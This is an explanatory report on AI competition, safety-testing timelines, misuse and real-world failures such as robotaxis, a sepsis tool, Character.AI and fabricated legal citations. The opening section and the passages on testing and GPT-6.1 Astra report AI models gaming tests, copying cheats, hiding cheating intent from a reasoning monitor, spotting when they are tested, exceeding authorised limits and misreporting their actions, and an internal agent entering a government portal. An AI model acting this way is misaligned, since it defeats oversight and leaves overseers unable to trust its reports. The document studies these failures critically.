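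Results for one model may not apply to others in the same family. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Some evidence supports the engineering view. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. Inspection can therefore reveal something about how a model interprets its situation.

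Training a model against a detector can also backfire, because the model may learn to evade it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers used the monitor's verdicts in training, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning.

Neither experiment involved a model that behaved well in minor roles to obtain a major one. Vaid varied what agents could see, but not the importance of the task. There is good evidence that models behave differently in different settings, but much weaker evidence that they would wait for a major role before misbehaving.

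### Attackers need not wait

A hospital may take months to buy an AI tool, train its staff and change its procedures, but a criminal needs only access to a model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this difference in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

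Learning from early adopters works badly for misuse because the early adopters are the attackers. They have good reason to hide what they learn, and their victims may never have used AI. Restricting the best models would not delay attackers for long either, since Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism partly on the history of computer security. Automatic tools that anyone could download have long been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Yet these tools became important for defence, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rougher, and that for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. For biological attacks, they stress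 the steps that remain difficult even with AI's help, such as obtaining materials, using specialised equipment and acquiring practical skill.

Slow adoption can also make misuse more dangerous by delaying defence. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are often poorly defended. If criminals start using a new model a week after its release, and a hospital takes a year to adopt a security tool based on the same model, the criminals have a 51-week head start.

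## Does competition close the window?

AI developers compete to build and release better models, firms compete to profit from using them, and states compete for military and economic advantage. A race among developers mainly shortens the release lag and the testing that happens during it. A race among firms or armies leads them to depend on AI sooner. The evidence that developers and armies are rushing is stronger than the evidence that ordinary firms are.

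### When would developers slow down by themselves?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without government coercion. In their model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, a race. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below that level. Once the leading firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

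A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, *β*, so two firms that advance together both gain. Their profits grow at rate *α* − *β* if they race, and at only *g*(*α* − *β*) if they pace themselves by keeping exactly level with safety, but pacing carries no risk.

In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant *λ* whenever capability is above the safety level. If the firms discount the future at rate *r*, each firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, are worth

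1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace, and 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if both race.

Pacing yields more when *λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). With *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.04, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or a disaster risk of about 2% a year.

Passing that threshold makes mutual restraint possible but does not end the race. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. If one firm will race regardless, the other cannot make the world safe by slowing down, because the faster firm still pushes capability past the safety level. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.06, this second threshold is 5% a year. The next table uses these figures and a discount rate of 8%.

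| Yearly disaster rate | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 20.0 | Racing only |
| 3% | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 16.7 | 10.0 | Pacing only |

At a 3% risk, both firms would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two thresholds fall to 0.8% and 2%, so a 3% risk is enough to rule out a permanent race.

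The model suits catastrophes better than ordinary failures. A breach of a health agency's website does not end the profits of every AI company, and the firms in the model ignore harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted that harm. They also assume that safety advances through learning over time, at the same speed whatever the firms do. If people learned about AI's dangers mainly by using it, slower development could slow safety too.

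### Why secrecy feeds the race

Companies often have better models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that rivals see each advance only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for *L* years before its rival reacts, and it keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) even if the rival then races too. With *g* at 0.5 and a one-year lag, that lead equals six months of development at full speed.

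Under the table's assumptions, a disaster rate of 2.1% is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, but restraint breaks down if the lag is longer than about seven months. At 2.5%, restraint holds for lags of up to almost three years, and at 3%, up to about six years. Above 5%, it holds for a lag of any length.

These periods are long partly because the example assumes slow growth. If every rate were ten times as high, which may be closer to the pace of the AI industry, the lags would be a tenth as long. A disaster rate of 25% a year would then support restraint only if the lag were shorter than about three and a half months.

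A long release lag can therefore intensify the race even though it gives developers more time for testing. The solution is to keep the delay but end the secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could track progress inside companies, so that rivals would learn sooner if a company sped up.

But more openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which firms cannot restart once they stop, and each is unsure whether its rival is rational. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Monitoring helps once it is fast enough.

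An AI system can be dangerous before its release, contrary to another assumption of the model of hidden progress. In the Medicare breach, for example, an internal OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. Secrecy about internal models can hide failures as well as progress.

### How much faster do rivals go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting there takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule limits how much computing power each uses for capability research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule.

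Developers in this model hurry for three reasons. They prefer early profits to late ones, they bear only part of the danger their speed creates, and arriving first improves their chance of commercial leadership. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. The first two reasons could justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so competition for leadership must explain the rest.

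These results are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, and then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to race at that speed. The contest was therefore certain to have a large effect. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share of the extra risk falls from 65% to 44%, averaged across two methods of calculation.

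Gan's model is more useful for comparing policies. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. An agreement to test AI models more carefully may not slow the race, because in Gan's model each company still gains as much from going faster. For example, the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

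### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and that one tester called the new schedule "reckless".

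Published figures for outside testers partly support the report. The table draws on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who compiled it with AI help and checked only some of the entries.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
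| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The sharpest fall came before September 2024, and there has been no steady trend since. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only GPT-5 came close, with METR first receiving it four weeks before release.

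The list includes only cases where someone disclosed the dates, and different testers were looking for different things. Developers may also have tested the models themselves for much longer.

Testers can discover less when they have little time with a model. With three weeks or less of access, they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

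A developer also needs time to consider the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, asks companies to disclose how much time their safety teams had for this, because in some past releases they had only hours or days.

Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Testers therefore need more time, although better methods can partly make up for a lack of it. OpenAI's technique of replaying old conversations with a new model, for example, can produce many realistic tests quickly.

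Competition is a likely reason for the shorter schedules but not the only possible one. Developers now release models more often, and a six-month test makes little sense for a model that its developer will replace after three months. Smaller steps between models may also need less testing, provided that each new model behaves much like the last. During a longer test, the developer may also keep changing the model, so outsiders may finish a careful study of a version that nobody will use.

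### Developers as their own first users

Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a study that found AI agents doing significant engineering work inside AI companies. Competition encourages early internal use because a company that uses its best model to help build the next one can move faster than a rival that waits for testing to finish.

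Internal use can begin with fewer safeguards than the public would get. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies had often not put internal safeguards in place.

The window for a developer's own staff opens with this first internal use, before the public release. If engineers let an unreleased model write and check much of their code, the company could come to depend on it before anyone outside knows it exists. Managers would then find it hard to withdraw the model over a serious fault, because doing so would slow work on its replacement. No published study measures how close any company is to that point.

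Internal users are also well placed to discover failures. They are few, they know the technology, and their employer keeps the logs and can switch the model off. OpenAI switched off its long-running model when staff saw unwanted behaviour. But someone has to be looking for failures, and a safety check tied to the release date may come too late. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public launch.

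### The model that OpenAI held back

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that it may be impossible to reconcile the race for AI supremacy with safety. Six days after the article appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

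In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised limits, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Failing both is worse than failing either alone, because a model that exceeds its instructions and hides it is harder to catch.

This is good evidence that competition doesn't always override a bad test result. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a crowded market because of faults it had found during the release lag, so users never had to discover them. It may also have had a commercial reason to do so, because few businesses want an agent that ignores its limits and misreports what it has done.

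The delay was short, however. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The episode shows that a leading developer could tolerate losing a few weeks, which is much easier than losing a year. Anthropic also decided in November to delay training its next model by weeks.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that it should not be left to a private company. The same company could decide differently next time if it had a stronger rival or less money. The tests were also OpenAI's own, and the public learned of the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

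### Firms that fear falling behind

Many executives admit that competition affects what they buy. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The question covered technology in general, so the 64% does not measure how many firms bought AI for this reason. Respondents also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects in recent years had delivered the expected return.

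Such fear could make adoption even faster than the already excessive pace that Acemoglu and Lensman expect from firms that ignore harm to others. The fear can be rational for each firm. An insurer that adopts a faulty claims tool alone loses customers to its competitors, but if all insurers adopt the same tool, customers have nowhere better to go. A manager may therefore be more afraid of waiting alone than of being wrong along with everyone else.

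Buying to keep up with rivals also weakens the argument that AI will have to earn trust through a track record, because a long list of customers is then poor evidence that a tool works. Thalidomide's popularity in Europe was similarly poor evidence that it was safe.

Adoption figures suggest that many firms can resist the competitive pressure to adopt AI. About three quarters of US firms in the Census Bureau's survey still do not use it, which would be hard to explain if fear of rivals usually overcame caution. The pressure may be greater among large firms, where use is rising fastest.

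Buying AI hastily also does not necessarily make a firm dependent on it. A firm that buys 5,000 chatbot subscriptions to reassure its shareholders can cancel them the next year, unless it has since dismissed staff or redesigned its work to justify the expense.

### States and armies

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry between countries will lead to careless civilian use of AI. They argue that a government that lets hospitals or power companies use unsafe AI mostly harms its own people, and so has little reason to race. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. Because accidents affected people nearby, nuclear power provoked a backlash that held it back in many countries. They add that talk of a race between the United States and China has been about building models, and that there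 has been no matching rush to adopt them carelessly.

The comparison is persuasive for accidents with local effects and an obvious cause. It is weaker for slow or hidden harms, which a government might accept without realising it, and for AI agents that can damage systems abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a government in a great-power conflict might knowingly accept harm at home to help its AI industry win.

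Military AI has moved much faster. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that called for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The 30-day target leaves little time to learn from anyone else's experience with a model, although the military may not use it in combat that soon. Later that winter, the Defense Department got six months to phase out Claude. If models take that much longer to remove than to adopt, the military will often depend on ones whose faults it has had little time to find.

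The war with Iran that began on 28 February gave an early example of what such speed can mean. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so they may have spent much longer on each target, but commanders still had to review a very large number of decisions in a day.

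One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. AI's role is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's Claude model was reportedly part of the system. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that humans make the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

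These explanations can overlap. Software may process an old record as designed, and an officer under time pressure may approve the result without checking whether the building is still in military use. Investigators would need the system's logs and the officers' accounts to tell how much each contributed, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

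Minab is therefore weak evidence that an AI model failed, but it shows how war can make it harder to learn what went wrong. The deaths were immediately obvious, but the evidence about their cause stayed with the organisation that carried out the strike. A hospital can also suspend a suspect tool during an investigation with little disruption, whereas an army at war is much less likely to do so because it fears giving its enemy an advantage.

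### How the steamboat race ended

Narayanan and Kapoor list US steamboats among the industries where regulation ended a race to cut corners on safety. Owners and captains competed on speed, and passengers could not judge the condition of a boiler. Commercial steamboat service began in 1807, and a boiler explosion killed several people as early as 1816. By the late 1840s, explosions had killed well over 2,000 people in the United States.

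Congress's first steamboat safety law, passed in 1838, required boiler inspections but gave inspectors no clear standards, and boats kept exploding. A much stricter law in 1852 required pressure tests for boilers, limited their working pressure, introduced licences for engineers and pilots, and set up a federal inspection service. Deaths from explosions fell in the years that followed, but in April 1865 the boilers of the badly overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people.

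The steamboat case supports the claim that rules can end a race, because every owner had to meet the same standard, so nobody lost business by using a safer boiler. It is much weaker evidence that rules will arrive in time. The danger was plain by 1816, but the effective law came 36 years later, when much of the country's trade and travel already relied on steamboats.

AI experts also seem to think rules could reduce the danger from rivalry. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, they put the chance at 10% or less, though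 they put five other risks above 10%.

The estimates in Saeri and colleagues' survey are opinions, and the survey counted financial losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths. Respondents were less optimistic about the dangerous capabilities of AI systems themselves, for which the estimated chance of a catastrophe stayed above 10% even with the safety measures.

Engineers already knew how to build and test safer steamboat boilers, so Congress could correct the fault without taking the boats off the rivers, and dependence on the boats did not prevent reform. The same may not be true of every AI system. If a widely used AI model had a fault that nobody knew how to remove, a regulator would have to choose between tolerating the fault and withdrawing the model.

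## When early users expose a failure, does anyone act?

Robotaxis, a hospital warning tool, companion chatbots and AI-written court filings all failed while most people could still manage without them. None was as hard to give up as steamboats were in 1852, yet responses still took from about three weeks to more than three years.

| Failure | First public use | First known harm or error | Recognised by someone able to act | Correction | Response lag |
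|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | 2022 | 2 October 2023 | Within days | Permits suspended, 24 October 2023 | About 3 weeks |
| Waymo cars enter freeway work zones | November 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | Freeway ban, 11 November 2026 | Less than a year |
| Epic's tool misses sepsis | By 2018 | December 2018 | June 2021 | New version, October 2022 | About 15 months |
| Character.AI harms minors (alleged) | Autumn 2022 | November 2023 | October 2024 | Open-ended chats end for under-18s, November 2025 | About 13 months |
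| Chatbots invent court cases | November 2022 | March 2023 | June 2023 | Incomplete | Over 3 years |

The table counts halting a service as a correction, because a halt stops the harm even if the fault remains. For Epic, the date of first known harm is that of the earliest patients in the study that exposed the fault, though the first harm probably occurred earlier.

### Robotaxis

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet there. On 2 October a human driver struck a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres.

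The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, before the service had time to grow. It accused the company of failing to show officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

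Alphabet's Waymo expanded much more slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009, opened driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix in 2020, and didn't offer them on freeways until November 2025. Before it enters a new city, it tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

This caution did not prevent a recurring fault. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the construction site incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

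The DMV said that cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Those measures therefore did not end the response lag. Waymo had also halted freeway rides in the state over safety for the second time in 2026, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Over the year, freeway service had grown from three metropolitan areas to five. Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists the five in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

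Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas, although the order covered only California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California ban will last until the company corrects the problems. Waymo gave up fairly little by pausing, because its cars could still use city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). A product is much easier to correct when its operator can withdraw part of it without shutting down the rest.

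Fortune also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, even though it comes from the company, but an average can hide a dangerous fault in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in every thousand is in a work zone, where a robotaxi is ten times as likely as a human driver to be in an injury crash. If it has 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, it still has 81% fewer overall.

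The same mileage is weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be normal over 270 million miles. Chance alone could easily halve or double such a small number.

By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and one had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Many recalls of AI medical devices were also unresolved.

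### Did the safer company win?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they believe that safety helped to cause the differences in business success among self-driving car companies. Waymo had a strong safety culture, the best safety results and the most successful business. Cruise was about to close, and Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers, and the company faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to tell how much its attitude to safety would hurt its business.

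Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, especially when the outcome for one of them was still open. Funding also mattered, because robotaxis lose large sums for years, and Alphabet kept paying while General Motors did not. The argument is most convincing for Cruise, because Cruise could not carry driverless passengers in its main market without a permit. But in that case the DMV made safety commercially important. Passengers could hardly have judged for themselves which company's cars were safer.

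The chatbot industry, which needed no permits, provides a counterexample. Lawyers for families who sued Character.AI say that its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had developed. In August 2024 Google rehired both and licensed some of their company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). If the lawyers are right about why the founders left, Google lost two leading engineers because of its caution and paid heavily to get them back.

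### Epic's sepsis tool

Epic supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals, so those hospitals could get its sepsis tool through software they already had. The company developed the tool with records from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using it.

In June of that year, Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the tool scored 0.63 in Michigan.

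| Result in Michigan | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with sepsis that the tool missed | 1,709 |
| Stays for which the tool would have raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alerts that were correct | 843 |

Doctors would have had about seven false alarms for every correct one. The chance of sepsis was 12% in hospital stays the tool flagged and 7% across all stays, so an alert gave doctors little information. Staff who get frequent false alarms can also learn to ignore the correct ones.

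The tool missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, a failure frequent enough for a large hospital to discover quickly. In a sample of 100 sepsis cases, a tool that catches a third of them would show a detection rate of roughly 24% to 42%, clearly too low for a warning system. Michigan admitted 100 sepsis patients about every two weeks. A hospital could have run the tool silently, compared its scores with what happened to the patients, and rejected it before any doctor saw an alert. But the results from Michigan appeared 30 months after the first patients in the study, when the tool was already widely used.

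Epic defended its tool, but in October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company was overhauling it. The new version relied less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' records before using it.

These changes came about 15 months after the study and addressed the main criticisms, but they could only help patients in hospitals that adopted the new version. No regulator had ordered hospitals to stop using the tool, so each had to decide for itself whether to switch it off, retrain it or keep using it as it was. The tool's accuracy also depended on each hospital's patients and on how its doctors worked, so a good result at one hospital was limited evidence that the tool would work well at another.

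### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots based on real or fictional characters. It launched in about autumn 2022, judging by an October 2026 court filing in which the company described its "4-year lifespan as an active platform" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026).

The earliest death that a family has publicly linked to the app was in November 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209* concerns a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had talked every day for three months with a chatbot called Hero. Her parents allege that the chatbot encouraged her to keep coming back and gave her no effective help when she talked about suicide.

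Hers was not the first case to become public. Her parents recovered 300 pages of conversations and sued in September 2025, 22 months after her death. A mother in Florida had already sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son that February. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* counts the Colorado case as the third of its kind, after the Florida suit and one against OpenAI. The order of the lawsuits can therefore hide how early a harm began, and an older case may still emerge.

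According to the AI Incident Database, the company added suicide-prevention resources in October 2024, almost a year after the girl's death. CBS News reported in its coverage of the Colorado lawsuit that Google and Apple had until recently rated the app suitable for children 12 and over. Parents who relied on that rating had little reason to suspect a danger.

Stronger limits took another year. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company cited questions from regulators. By then several families were suing, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how seven companies' chatbots affected children.

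By the time Character.AI acted, most American teenagers had already tried a companion chatbot. In July 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% had tried one and more than half used them regularly. These figures cover all companion chatbots, so they do not measure Character.AI's own growth.

Some young users may also have found it hard to stop. The most vulnerable users can struggle to give up a chatbot even when society could easily do without it. Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours a day and planned to reduce this over the following weeks. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent.

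In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits without admitting liability. The settlement may have spared the families a trial, but it meant no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The surviving conversations made the harm easier to investigate than the effects of social media, but they cannot prove what would have happened without the app.

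Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Lawsuits and regulators had also deterred investors, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). But the company's safety failures may not fully explain the bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. From January to August, the company spent an average of about $7 million a month on computing, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month.

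Despite the lawsuits, the company increased its monthly subscription revenue from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and it introduced advertising in mid-2025. The number of users may have fallen late in this period. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put it at over 20 million a month in a January complaint against the company, while the bankruptcy declaration in October gave about 12 million. The two figures may measure different things, and the limits on minors could explain part of any decline.

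Bankruptcy did not remove the product either. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company expects the service to continue, but without the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026).

### Invented court cases

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch, two New York lawyers representing a passenger in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the two lawyers with a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

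Early discovery went about as well as it could have, since the mistake was easy to prove, the harm was small, and newspapers around the world reported it. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. He called that assumption naive in Willison (2025), *AI Hallucination Cases*.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where someone submitted material that AI had invented, mostly false citations. The database had 129 cases from 12 countries by about the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Charlotin listed 1,352 by April 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

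The early growth probably exaggerates the trend, because Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025 and has since found older ones. The database also leaves out false citations that no court noticed. More recent figures point to a decline:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, little more than half the third quarter's total. The counts for recent quarters are likely to rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, so the real fall may be smaller.

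Britain does not fit the pattern. The barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed and suspected cases by 3 September, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 by 28 October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The totals depend on when Lee found each case, so the increase doesn't prove that British lawyers and litigants became more careless that autumn.

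Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and regards invented citations as mainly a technical problem. If he is right, developers did more to correct the failure than the users judges had tried to deter. Publicity may still have helped, since more people now use AI for legal work. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of cases stays the same while use grows, each use is becoming less likely to produce an invented citation.

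Many of the people who make the mistake were unlikely to learn from the New York lawyers. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. They may not read legal news, and they have no legal career to lose. New litigants who have never heard of the problem also come to court every year.

Even lawyers who knew their brief cited invented cases did not always correct it properly. In *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who had to correct such a brief. Their corrected version, discussed in June 2026, contained more invented cases.

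Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another case, in which a court told a lawyer that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the decisions. The decisions were real, so checking only that each case existed would have missed the error. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

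Some courts have responded by changing the rules for everyone. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes that one state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The same article cites research that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from specialised legal research tools that look up real documents. Those tools have probably improved since, but the result shows why lawyers who bought them still needed to read the cases.

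### What made some responses faster

The four technologies differ in ways that help to explain their response lags.

| | Could people trace the harm? | Could one body halt use? | Could one operator fix every copy? | Who bore the cost at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Yes, from video and vehicle data | Yes, the DMV within California | Yes | People on the road |
| Epic's sepsis tool | Only by comparing many patients' records | Each hospital, for its own patients | No, hospitals had to adopt the new version | Patients and hospital staff |
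| Character.AI | Partly, from saved conversations | In practice, only the company | Yes | Users and their families |
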